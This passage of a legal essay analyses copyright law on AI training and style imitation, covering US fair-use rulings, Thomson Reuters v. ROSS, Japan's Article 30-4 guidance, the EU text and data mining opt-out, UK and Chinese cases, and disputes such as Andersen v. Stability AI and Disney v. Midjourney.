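A further difficulty is that no single book makes much difference to a model. If Meta had left one spy novel out of Llama's training data, Llama would write spy novels just as well, so the novel's author can hardly blame her lost sales on the copying of that book. The usual answer is that judges consider what would happen if everyone behaved as the defendant did. Meta copied spy novels in bulk, and Llama might write bad ones if it had been trained on none. But this complicates the evidence, because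 an author would have to show how much worse a model would be without the whole category of books, and how many sales would have been saved as a result.

Dilution would also give authors less than they may hope. It makes only the developer's copying unlawful, not the new novels, so a company that trained on licensed or very old books could flood the same market without owing other authors anything. Judge Chhabria thought that a developer who loses on fair use will often just have to buy a licence. Licence fees might provide some authors with income for a while, but they wouldn't restore lost readership.

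He seems right that the comparison with schoolchildren cannot settle the fourth factor, because that factor concerns market effects, which depend partly on quantity. It is less clear that the factor should count lawful competition. Brauneis's imaginary novelist, who learned from an unlawful copy of Hemingway, owes the estate nothing for the school sales her book took. It would be odd, though not contradictory, for judges to ignore such sales when calculating damages but rely on them when deciding whether the copying was fair.

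The two judges treated piracy differently. Judge Alsup held Anthropic to roughly the standard that applies to a person, who may not download a pirated novel just because she means to learn from it. Judge Chhabria, although he had rejected the comparison with human learning, gave Meta more freedom than a human learner has. He considered Meta's downloads in light of their eventual purpose, and since training was transformative, he treated the downloading as part of a transformative use. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to other people while downloading them, as file-sharing software often does.

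### The Copyright Office

The Copyright Office had rejected the comparison six weeks earlier, in its May 2025 report on generative AI training. The first of its two main reasons was that a student has no general right to copy books for her own education, and the Office saw no grounds for allowing more copying when a computer does it. Brauneis makes much the same point with the photocopied library novel.

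The second was that machines learn differently in ways that matter to copyright. People keep imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personalities and experience, while training involves perfect copies and almost instant analysis. The resulting model can create at superhuman speed and scale. The Office quoted Brauneis in support.

The first reason is sound. The second is weaker than it looks because it compares a person's memory with a developer's files. Her memory is better compared with the model's weights, which keep very little of the exact wording of most books. The developer's files correspond to the photocopies on her shelf, which are also perfect copies. Speed and scale are real differences, but they bear more on market harm than on whether the model has learned.

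The Office also endorsed the theory of market dilution, while acknowledging that this was uncharted territory. Under this theory, a model could harm an author's market by producing work in a similar style, even though copyright does not protect style as such. Hollie Mengert might have no claim against the pictures that the Reddit user's model makes, but the competition from them could still help her show that copying her illustrations to train it was not fair use.

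EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* summarises the report as finding that some training uses may be fair and others may not. The Office put non-commercial research that doesn't allow anyone to get the works back out at the fair end of the range, and copying from pirate sites to make competing works when licences are reasonably available at the other. Its advice does not bind judges. Judge Chhabria reached a similar view of dilution, but Judge Alsup did not.

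### Westlaw's headnotes

The first appeals court to rule on AI training heard a case about legal research. Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes to judicial opinions. These are short summaries of the points of law, which its editors try to keep under 800 characters. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up founded by three computer science students, wanted to build a rival service that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from about ten million opinions, which anyone is free to copy.

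Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" answer was usually the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS then used the memos to teach its system which passages answer which questions. The system was not generative, so users saw only judges' words.

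The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared a batch of 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the opinions. For 2,243 of them, he found that the memo's question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could deny the copying. Bibas (2025) opened *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* by remarking that "a wise man knows when he is wrong", and abandoned his 2023 decision to leave fair use to a jury.

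The Third Circuit agreed with his second opinion on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and the comparison between human and machine learning played little part in it. The people who wrote the memos had copied the headnotes, and ROSS did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for what they did. They would probably also have infringed if they had put the same questions into a printed study guide to compete with Westlaw.

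The court's reasoning about purpose, which *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes in detail, could reach further. ROSS argued that it had used the headnotes only inside its training process and never showed them to customers. The judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but they looked at what the training was for. ROSS used the headnotes to build a product that helps lawyers find the law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for. The judges called this use "minimally transformative, at best".

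ROSS relied on *Authors Guild v. Google* and *Sega*, but the court rejected both comparisons. Google's search engine could send readers to the books, whereas ROSS advertised its service against Westlaw's in the hope that customers would switch, and some law firms did. In *Sega*, Accolade had needed to copy Sega's code to reach the functional parts, but ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions. It used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

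ROSS also pointed out that it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The 2,243 headnotes at issue are about a tenth of that amount. The judges replied that each headnote is a complete work and that ROSS had taken more than it needed. Judge Bibas had decided this factor in ROSS's favour, which shows how much room the four factors leave for judgement.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves based the Third Circuit's stated holding on ROSS's highly similar purpose and its ambition to compete directly with Westlaw. In Brinsa's account, Thomson Reuters won the fourth factor because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Some reports describe a broader holding. Mills says the court decided that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. That resembles Judge Bibas's statement in the court below, quoted by the law firm Ballard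 Spahr (2025), that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". Judge Chhabria rejected that argument in *Kadrey*, so trial judges disagree about it, and the appeals court's stated holding does not resolve the disagreement.

Advocates have read the decision in predictable ways. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) takes the view in its title. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says that the court got the merger doctrine wrong and did fair use a disservice. The complaint about merger has some force, because there are a limited number of ways to summarise a point of law accurately in 800 characters. But the judges thought the editors still had to choose which points to cover and what to include. The court left open whether a headnote that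 repeats an opinion word for word is protected.

The developers of general chatbots can distinguish the case fairly easily. People use ChatGPT to write emails, fix computer code and plan holidays, so its purpose overlaps only partly with that of any novel in its training data. There is also no free collection of recent fiction that would serve as well, whereas there was one of judicial opinions. The Mengert model is harder to defend, because its maker copied an illustrator's pictures to build something whose only purpose is to make illustrations with the same general look. The best point in its favour is that he gave it away, which would count for something under the first factor but would do little to reduce the harm to her market.

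### The New York cases

Law360 reports that copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the Third Circuit's reasoning almost immediately. The most important test may come in New York, where the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and other publishers have joined the litigation. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works at stake at 10.8 million. Both sides have argued over whether the judge should decide fair use without a trial. As of early November 2026, he had not ruled, and no American appeals court had ruled on a generative model.

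On 30 October OpenAI published extracts from twenty briefs supporting it, filed by librarians, law professors, trade groups, an investment firm, the US government and others. One trade group argued that developers copy works to analyse them and that nobody consumes the copies, which is close to Sag's argument about non-expressive use. Sag filed a brief too. Several of the briefs attack market dilution. OpenAI chose the extracts and left out anything filed for the publishers, so they are better evidence of how many organisations support OpenAI than of who is right.

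The government's support is more surprising, given what the Copyright Office had written the year before. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the government told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability. The news organisations answered that the companies want to be able to copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

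The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief for neither side. According to Rijo, its position is that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but having the chatbot fetch web pages and reproduce them in its answers probably was not. That distinction makes sense for news, because a reader who gets the article from ChatGPT has little reason to visit the newspaper's site, and that loss doesn't depend on any theory of dilution.

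A ruling on newspapers may not help illustrators much, whichever side wins. News reports are largely factual, which makes copying them easier to excuse under the second fair use factor, and they lose their value quickly. An illustrator's pictures are creative throughout and can earn money for decades. But the *Times* can search ChatGPT's answers for its own sentences, while an illustrator whose style a model has learned may find no output that matches any one of her pictures.

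## How do other countries treat training and the imitation of style?

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors' lawyers were the first to compare training a model to teaching a person to read and write. They wanted to show that authors should control both, but, as Smit notes, Judge Alsup adopted the comparison and used it against them. Lawyers in Japan and the European Union have less need of the comparison because legislators there have passed exceptions for copying works so that computers can analyse them. A judge can apply these exceptions without deciding whether a model learns as a person does. Much about them is still open to dispute, including whether they cover a developer who wants to imitate one artist's style.

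### Japan's rule about enjoyment

Loading a work into a computer counts as reproduction in Japan, so a developer needs either permission or an exception. Article 30-4 of the Japanese Copyright Act provides a very broad exception. It lets anyone use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if their purpose is not to enjoy, or let someone else enjoy, "the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work". The article lists data analysis as an example, meaning extracting, comparing or classifying words, sounds or images from a large number of works. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

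*'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* (Ueno, 2024) traces Japan's copyright exception for text and data mining to 2009, when Japan became the first country to have one. The Japanese parliament widened it in 2018, before anyone was selling image generators. Both companies and researchers can rely on it, copyright owners cannot opt out, and developers don't need to have obtained the works lawfully. Ueno has called Japan a paradise for machine learning.

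Sag and Bracha want American judges to accept that copying does no harm when nobody receives the expression, and Article 30-4 makes roughly that principle law. It also gives developers the advantage over people that Atkinson complains about. A company may copy a novel for computer analysis, even from a pirated file, while a student who copies it to read needs another exception.

### Style and expression in the 2024 guidance

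Once image generators became popular, many people in Japan wanted to know how far the exception went. The Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* explains that officials did not want to wait for court precedents to accumulate. An expert committee under the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which the office is part of, met seven times, received 24,938 public comments and published a "General Understanding on AI and Copyright" on 15 March 2024. The document does not bind judges, and Ueno, who sat on the committee, stresses that it gives only the committee's provisional views.

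The committee thought that Article 30-4 does not apply if a developer intends both to analyse a work's expression and to let people enjoy it. Its main example is someone who further trains an existing model on certain works, intending it to output all or part of their original expression. Even without that intention, further training on a small amount of data can fall outside the exception.

The guidance treats style as an idea. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, a picture does not infringe just because it is in the same style as somebody's work, but a person who trains a model to imitate one creator's style may still have a purpose of enjoyment. Both can be true because one creator's pictures can share more than a style. If an illustrator always draws the same fox in the same red scarf, a model trained only on her pictures will probably learn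 to draw that fox, which is expression.

The maker of the Mengert model did much of what the committee described. He could answer that he wanted only Mengert's general look and that the model's compositions are new. A Japanese judge would then have to decide whether that look is style or expression. American judges have found that question very difficult, and the Japanese statute doesn't make it easier.

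It may also be hard to prove what a developer intended. The committee said that a few outputs overlapping with the training works do not normally show a purpose of enjoyment, but that overlaps occurring "remarkably frequently" may be evidence of one. The committee added "remarkably" after Ueno objected that, without it, companies might think they had to prevent even frequent overlaps.

Some Japanese scholars think this inquiry is a mistake, because Article 30-4 names data analysis as an example of a use without enjoyment. Ueno finds the committee's reading understandable. Article 47-5 lets services that analyse works show users minor extracts, such as the matching passages a plagiarism detector displays. If Article 30-4 already covered analysis meant to reproduce expression, there would be little need for Article 47-5.

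### Lost commissions in Japan

The committee disagreed most sharply over something close to market dilution. Suppose a developer trains a model only on Akira Toriyama's manga, and it produces large numbers of pictures that share his style but none of his original expression. People may buy those pictures instead of his. The committee had to consider whether such losses unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. If they do, the proviso would make the training unlawful.

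Most committee members thought that lost demand did not count under the proviso. But "a certain number" thought it might, because the interests in the proviso need not be the same as the harm from infringement. According to Ueno, this was the only place where the committee recorded a minority opinion in the main text rather than a footnote.

Ueno sides with the majority. Because copyright does not protect artists from competition in style, he doubts that a loss from such competition unreasonably prejudices their interests as copyright owners. He also points out that Article 30-4 allows engineers to take software apart to see how it works, and doubts that this becomes unlawful when they use the unprotected methods they learn to write a rival program. Finally, he worries that the minority's reading would discourage companies from developing specialised models.

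The software example is Ueno's best argument, and it resembles the reasoning in *Sega v. Accolade*. The minority can reply that the proviso refers to the owner's interests in general, and that it would be strange for Article 30-4 to protect owners only from outputs that infringe anyway. The members in effect split the same way as Judges Alsup and Chhabria, which suggests that an exception for training doesn't settle which lost sales matter.

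Everyone on the committee agreed that the proviso protects databases sold for data analysis. In July 2024 the Agency published a checklist suggesting that authors could legally prevent unauthorised training by selling their works as a dataset. Ueno thinks this could mislead authors. Copying enough of the dataset may infringe the copyright in the database, which covers its creative selection or arrangement, but this does not in itself infringe the copyright in each picture. An illustrator therefore can't opt out of training by selling a dataset.

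The guidance is stricter about what models produce. Infringement in Japan requires similarity and "dependence", meaning that the later work derives from the earlier one. Ueno says that a person who has completely forgotten a work may escape liability because there is no dependence. If a model was trained on the work, however, the committee would generally presume dependence, even if the user did not know the work. The user may be able to rebut this by showing that technical safeguards prevent the model from reproducing its training works. A Japanese court that followed the guidance would therefore be stricter with a model than with a person over similar output, although it would be more lenient over learning from existing works.

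### The European opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits copying for text and data mining but lets copyright owners opt out in some cases. It defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone else, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for mining unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

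The directive is older than the current image generators, and some scholars doubt that "mining" includes training them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 suggests that legislators thought it did. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. But the Munich court in GEMA's case did not think the exception covered training itself.

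Unlike Japanese law, the opt-out doesn't require an illustrator to prove what the developer was trying to do. If Mengert had reserved her rights properly and somebody in France had trained a model on her pictures anyway, Article 4 would not excuse the copies, even if the model reproduced only her style. In practice, the developer's software also has to detect her reservation, and her pictures may be on dozens of sites she doesn't control.

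Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, calls the opt-out a balanced approach but says it can work only if owners reserve their rights in a standard, machine-readable form. He also admits that "balance" is a flattering word for a trade-off, since easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners. Meta paid for the research, which is relevant to his question of whether protecting creators justifies giving up economic growth.

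### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The first case about generative AI to reach the EU's highest court arose from a chatbot's summary of a Hungarian news article. In July 2023, Like Company's news site about Lake Balaton reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium there. A user later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article. Gemini described a special pool 25 metres long and public criticism of the project, neither of which was in the article, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

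Like Company sued Google in Budapest over Gemini's training and its answers. It relied on a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, not on copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, which held a hearing in March 2026.

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, said they should not answer the two questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also thought that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He added that the mining exception generally allows training on protected works, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

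This is useful support for developers, though Szpunar (2026) warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are only provisional. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Szpunar accepted that free training would reduce licensing revenue but noted that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such. Judge Alsup had said much the same.

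On Gemini's answers, Szpunar proposed that a chatbot that fetches an article can infringe the publisher's right either by getting round a paywall or another effective barrier, or by reusing the article's form of expression in its answer so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The facts in the article remain free to use. The Reuters headline *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reflects this half of the opinion, but Szpunar did not think the dolphin summary met his test.

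Szpunar also thought that publishers who can block chatbots are in a strong bargaining position. Schrepel disagrees, pointing out that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results. An illustrator who needs clients to find her pictures could face the same problem. A right to refuse is much less useful to her if she loses more work by using it than she would lose to the model.

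The opinion does not bind the Court. As of early December 2026 the judges were still deliberating, so the EU had no final answer on whether the exception covers training.

### Britain keeps its old rule

The United Kingdom also has a text and data mining exception, but it covers only non-commercial research. Companies that copy protected works in Britain for commercial training therefore need a licence, as Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) confirms.

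The government wanted to change this. In December 2024 it began a consultation on four options: do nothing, require a licence in all cases, allow mining without an opt-out, or allow mining with an opt-out. It preferred the last, which resembles the EU's rule. The consultation received 11,520 responses (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*).

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, dropped that preference and adopted none of the other options. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the government cited a lack of evidence and the differences between other countries' laws. Another firm, Simmons & Simmons, thinks the government ruled out an exception without an opt-out, while Osborne Clarke (2026) says all the options remain open. A week before the report, the House of Lords had recommended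 a licensing system and rejected any exception for commercial mining.

Britain's rule is strict, but companies can easily avoid it because it applies only to copying in Britain. Getty had to drop its claim about training for this reason. A company can train a model in Japan and then offer it to British customers, and Getty's appeal will help decide whether copyright owners have any legal remedy when that happens.

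English law is fairly clear that copyright does not protect mere style or technique. The Court of Appeal held this in *Norowzian v Arks* (1999), where a film director complained that a Guinness advertisement had imitated the jump cuts in his short film of a man dancing. Lord Justice Nourse gave the example of Seurat, who could not have sued another artist for using exactly his technique to paint a scene in Provence. This example concerns a single artist's manner, unlike the American example of Picasso and Cubism, although the new painting has a different subject.

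### Ultraman in China

China has no statutory exception for text and data mining. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to respect intellectual property in training but do not specify when training infringes it. The best-known court cases concern Ultraman, a superhero from Japanese television.

In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found a website liable because its users could generate pictures of Ultraman by typing prompts, and awarded 10,000 yuan. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* notes that the court ruled only a month and three days after the filing. According to LegalTechTalk's *Chinese Court Takes on First Copyright Case Against Generative AI Platform*, the operator said that it had not trained the model but had acquired it from somebody else. This made the case a poor test of whether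 training infringes copyright.

A second case, in Hangzhou, is closer to Mengert's. The defendant ran a platform where users could upload pictures, choose an existing model and train it a little further. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that users did this with pictures of Ultraman. The resulting model was similar in style to the originals, but its cover and sample pictures were also substantially similar to Ultraman himself.

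The platform argued that it only provided a network service and had not supplied the pictures. In September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court held it liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement but rejected an unfair competition claim. The court awarded 30,000 yuan, a tenth of what the claimant sought, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports. The claimant appealed, and a higher court ruled that December. The award was still 30,000 yuan when the Internet Court announced the result in February 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*.

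The users' method was much the same as the Reddit user's, so the case suggests that a site that hosts such models can be liable for them. But Ultraman is a character, and copyright protects his particular face and suit. An illustrator whose pictures share only a style would find it harder to win on this reasoning.

The table assumes the developer copies the works in the place named. The TRIPS rule on ideas and expression binds all four jurisdictions, but Japan's guidance and the English court said most explicitly that copyright does not protect style.

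| Place | Does training need permission? | Is style alone protected? | Leading source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Usually not, unless the developer also wants to reproduce the works' expression | No, according to the 2024 guidance | Article 30-4, with Ueno on the guidance |
| European Union | Probably not for lawfully accessible works, unless the owner opts out; judgment pending | Generally not | Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 directive, with Szpunar |
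| United Kingdom | Yes, for commercial training | No | UK Government on training; *Norowzian v Arks* on style |
| China | Unsettled | Not decided in the Ultraman cases | The Hangzhou judgments, with Chambers |

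## When does an AI output in an artist's style infringe?

Hollie Mengert could not sue over many of the pictures used to train the Mengert model, because she does not own them. For *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) interviewed both Mengert and the man who made the model. Mengert recognised many of the thirty-two training illustrations as work for clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, which had paid for and owned them. She would have refused permission if he had asked, although she had no right to grant or refuse it for the pictures her clients owned.

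The maker was Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada who hoped to produce a series of comic books. He didn't know Mengert's work until he tried to help another Reddit user who was getting poor results from it. He used DreamBooth, a technique Google researchers had announced a few months earlier for teaching an image generator a new subject or style from a handful of pictures. The training took about two and a half hours and cost less than two dollars.

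Mengert thought the model could more or less mimic her brush textures and rendering, and some of her colours and shapes, which she called the most superficial part of her art. She prides herself on expressions, appealing design and characters people can relate to, and she didn't see in the model's images the decisions she would make. It frustrated her that a tool with her name on it wasn't, in her view, really mimicking her style. Sobel sees more of a likeness, but admits that he couldn't explain why the images look like her work much better than "they just do."

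Mengert's criticism would help the defence. Brush texture and colour are close to technique, which anyone may use, while the expressions and characters she found missing are closer to what copyright protects. Sobel could reply that a combination of techniques may be protected even if anyone may use each one. But the sample pictures have plainly different compositions from hers, and on the decisions so far they probably don't infringe. Another picture from the same model might, because training on so few images can produce near-copies, and a near-copy of one illustration would infringe however original the model's other pictures were.

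Kalu told Baio that nobody can copyright a style and that the model doesn't store its training images. He compared what it does to "trying to recall a vivid memory from your past". The comparison helps him less than he thought, because a person who paints someone else's picture from a vivid memory infringes. He also conceded that his case was unusual because the model used artists' work to replace them. When he learned that Mengert was unhappy, he took her name off the model and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. Two days later he released another model, trained on forty images by the comic-book artist James Daly III.

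The clients' ownership also makes it awkward to claim copyright in the style itself. If copyright protected the general look of Mengert's Disney pictures, Disney would own that look, and she might need Disney's permission to draw in her usual style for anyone else.

### One fox, four prompts

Suppose an illustrator paints woodland picture books in muted greens, with grainy shadows and one patch of orange light in every picture. A dozen of the pictures have the same arrangement, with a small animal seen from behind at the lower left, a river running diagonally, and a lit window on the far bank under an enormous moon. Her best-known character is Pim, a fox with a torn ear, a striped red scarf and a brass key on a string. An image generator has trained on all her books.

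A user asks an AI for a picture-book image of a fox in a wood. If the result shares only the fox, the trees and a soft painted look with an illustrator's work, the illustrator has no case, because a judge would set aside the subject and the conventions of the genre and have nothing left to compare.

The user then adds "in the style of" and the artist's name. The new picture has her greens, grain and orange light, but in a scene she never painted. The name is strong evidence that the user wanted something from her work, and the training set shows that the developer had that work. Neither shows that the picture copies too much of what copyright protects. In the Ninth Circuit, a judge first compares specific, identifiable features and may end the case there. A jury considers the overall impression only if enough protected features match.

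Sobel warns that this procedure favours whatever is easiest to put into words. When someone asks for a princess in an airport in the style of the illustrator Mengert, the comparison counts the airport, which is easy to name, but leaves out everything that the word "Mengert" added to the picture. The user may therefore seem safe if Mengert never drew an airport. Sobel is right about the bias, though an expert witness could partly correct it. Mengert would probably still lose, as did the painter who sued Starbucks over bright colours and simple shapes.

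For the third picture, the user also describes the recurring composition of the fox from behind, the river, the window and the moon. The illustrator can now point to a particular painting, and the case begins to resemble Saul Steinberg's. In *Gross v. Seligman* (1914), a photographer sold the rights in a picture of a nude model, then photographed the same woman in much the same pose with a cherry between her teeth. The Second Circuit found infringement, citing close identities of pose, light and shade. The illustrator would have a good chance of reaching a jury if the window and moon were in the same places and the light fell in the same way, but not if the picture merely showed an animal by a moonlit river. Having a dozen paintings that the new one could match helps her, but if they vary much, the arrangement looks more like a formula, which anyone may use.

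Finally, the user asks for a photograph of Pim riding a bicycle through Paris. The greens, the grain and the composition are gone, and the picture looks less like her work than the second one did. But it probably gives her the strongest claim of the four, because it reproduces the ear, the scarf and the key.

### Why characters get more protection

American courts protect a character separately from any one picture of it. Sobel sets out the test the Ninth Circuit used when it protected the Batmobile. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be defined well enough for people to recognise it whenever it appears, and be especially distinctive, not a stock figure.

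A painter's style could meet much of this test, since people recognise a Mondrian they have never seen before and nobody would call his style stock. The test therefore doesn't fully explain why style gets less protection. A better explanation is that a right in style would restrict other artists more. Everyone else may still paint foxes, even in scarves, if the illustrator owns Pim, but they would need her permission to use her style for any subject if she owned that too. Judges also keep the right in a character fairly narrow. The Second Circuit held that a bumbling superhero in a television series did not infringe Superman.

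Large studios are in a much better position than most illustrators because they own many famous characters, and claims over copied characters are much easier to win than claims over style. On 11 June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, whose image generator had earned $300 million the year before, according to their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025). They call the service a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters. The complaint pairs Midjourney's pictures of Buzz Lightyear, Shrek, the Minions and many others with the studios' own. Disney also has some of the most recognisable house styles in animation, but these examples show characters.

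Most of the prompts named a character or a film, but at least two named neither. "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man, and "Pixar" produced Sulley, the furry monster from *Monsters, Inc.* A user who asks only for a genre or a studio's style therefore can't assume that the output won't infringe. If "Pixar" had produced a new monster with the same rounded, glossy look, Disney would have had a much weaker case, because only the style would have been copied.

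In its answer of 6 August, Midjourney (2025) compared training to the way people learn to draw, by absorbing patterns and techniques rather than memorising individual works. The comparison does not answer the claim about Spider-Man, whatever its merits as a defence of training, because a person who learned to draw that way would still infringe by selling pictures of him.

The case has moved slowly, and the court has joined it with a similar suit by Warner Bros. Midjourney says dozens of its subscribers have studio email addresses, and it has demanded details of how the studios use AI. According to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*, a magistrate judge ordered the studios in June 2026 to produce some of this information but rejected the broader requests. In July, *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reported that the company was still pressing for more. The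 information may embarrass the studios, but an employee's subscription doesn't give Midjourney permission to copy characters such as Darth Vader.

### The Ghibli pictures

Studio Ghibli, the Japanese company behind *Spirited Away*, also has famous characters, but most of the pictures people made in its style in 2025 did not show them. OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT on 25 March that year, and within days people had used it to make family photographs, news pictures and internet jokes look like stills from a Ghibli film.

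OpenAI said in the safety document it published with the generator that it would refuse requests for the style of a living artist. It then told the news site TechCrunch that it did allow "broader studio styles". That distinction is hard to defend here, because Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Ghibli and directed most of its best-known films, was alive, and a user who wanted his style only had to type the studio's name instead of his.

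Copyright law doesn't make this distinction either. In most countries copyright lasts for decades after the artist dies, and a studio can own copyrights just as a person can. The rule makes more sense as a courtesy to individuals who could lose commissions. It also spares them some of what Mengert minded most, which was having her name attached to the tool.

A family photograph redrawn with soft colours and large eyes probably doesn't infringe, because its composition comes from the photograph and it shares only a style with Studio Ghibli's films. If the generator adds Totoro, the picture contains a protected character. OpenAI seems to have recognised this difference later in 2025, after users filled its video generator, Sora, with famous characters. Altman promised copyright owners more control over characters, closer to an opt-in system, but did not extend that promise to styles. That October,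 a Japanese trade association that includes Studio Ghibli asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission.

### A summary with none of the style

A text can infringe the copyright in a novel without sounding like it. George R. R. Martin and other novelists are suing OpenAI in New York, and on 27 October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused OpenAI's request to dismiss their claim about ChatGPT's answers. One answer he considered was a detailed summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. He thought a jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel because it retold the plot and conveyed the characters and themes.

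Sobel cites an older Second Circuit case that supports the ruling. It concerned a book about the television series *Twin Peaks* that gave the plot twists and character development in the same order as the scripts. The judges thought this could make the book and the scripts substantially similar.

Under Judge Stein's reasoning, a chatbot's summary of Martin's work could infringe even though nobody would mistake it for his prose. By the same reasoning, a new story that imitated his prose perfectly but had new characters and events probably would not infringe. In fiction, then, what people usually call style may matter less than what happens in the work.

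Judge Stein allowed the claim to continue, but he did not find that the summary infringed, and he left fair use for later. The ruling is still a little worrying, because encyclopedias and reviewers also summarise plots. If a summary of this kind is similar enough to infringe, they have to rely on fair use. That would usually be a good defence, but they would be more secure if they didn't need one.

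### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, the artists who called Stable Diffusion a collage tool, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in January 2023. They first argued that every picture the model makes is an infringing derivative work because it derives from the training images. In the same complaint, they conceded that a picture made from a text prompt was unlikely to closely match any particular training image.

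Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint in October 2023 but let the artists amend it. He dismissed the copyright claims of McKernan and Ortiz, who had not registered their works, but let Andersen continue with her claim that Stability had copied her registered works for training. He also doubted that a claim about outputs could survive without some allegation of substantial similarity. That doubt was sound, because if deriving from a work in some way were enough to infringe it, a novelist would infringe every book she had learned from.

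The artists returned with more plaintiffs, added the AI company Runway as a defendant, and made two better arguments. One was that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their works, so anyone who distributes the model distributes those works. The other was that Stability had induced its users to infringe. In August 2024 Judge Orrick let both arguments go ahead. He did not think it mattered, at that stage, that the works might exist in the model only as mathematical representations. He also gave weight to Emad Mostaque's boast about compressing an enormous number of images into a small file. The boast was awkward for Stability because its defenders argue that the file is too small to contain the images.

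Some of the artists had typed their own names into Midjourney as prompts. The judge accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that the results resembled their work. Results like these suggest that the model was trained on an artist's pictures. But to prove that the model contains copies of those pictures, the artists will need outputs that match particular works.

Artists suing Midjourney also brought a claim outside copyright, based on the use of their names. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had posted a list of more than 4,700 artists whose styles the generator could supposedly imitate, including some of the plaintiffs. Judge Orrick let them argue that the list and Midjourney's promotional gallery misled customers into thinking these artists endorsed the product. A court can decide this claim without deciding whether a style is idea or expression, but the claim is of little use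 against a company that keeps artists' names out of its advertising.

The artists filed another version of their complaint in October 2024. The case was still before Judge Orrick on 29 August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's chart *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026). Sobel thinks the original complaint relied at least partly on style shared across many works, so the case could test whether a court will compare an output with an artist's whole body of work. The 2024 order does not settle that question, because it decided only what the artists may try to prove.

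### When the model has seen everything

A human illustrator who draws a fox very like Pim can defend herself by showing that she never saw Pim, but a developer whose training set includes Pim's books cannot. The studios suing Midjourney will soon have thorough evidence of what its models were trained on. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and its video model, into storage that the studios' lawyers control. The copy must include the captions, and a named person must swear that nothing is missing, according to *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), a news page from the campaign site PayAuthors.

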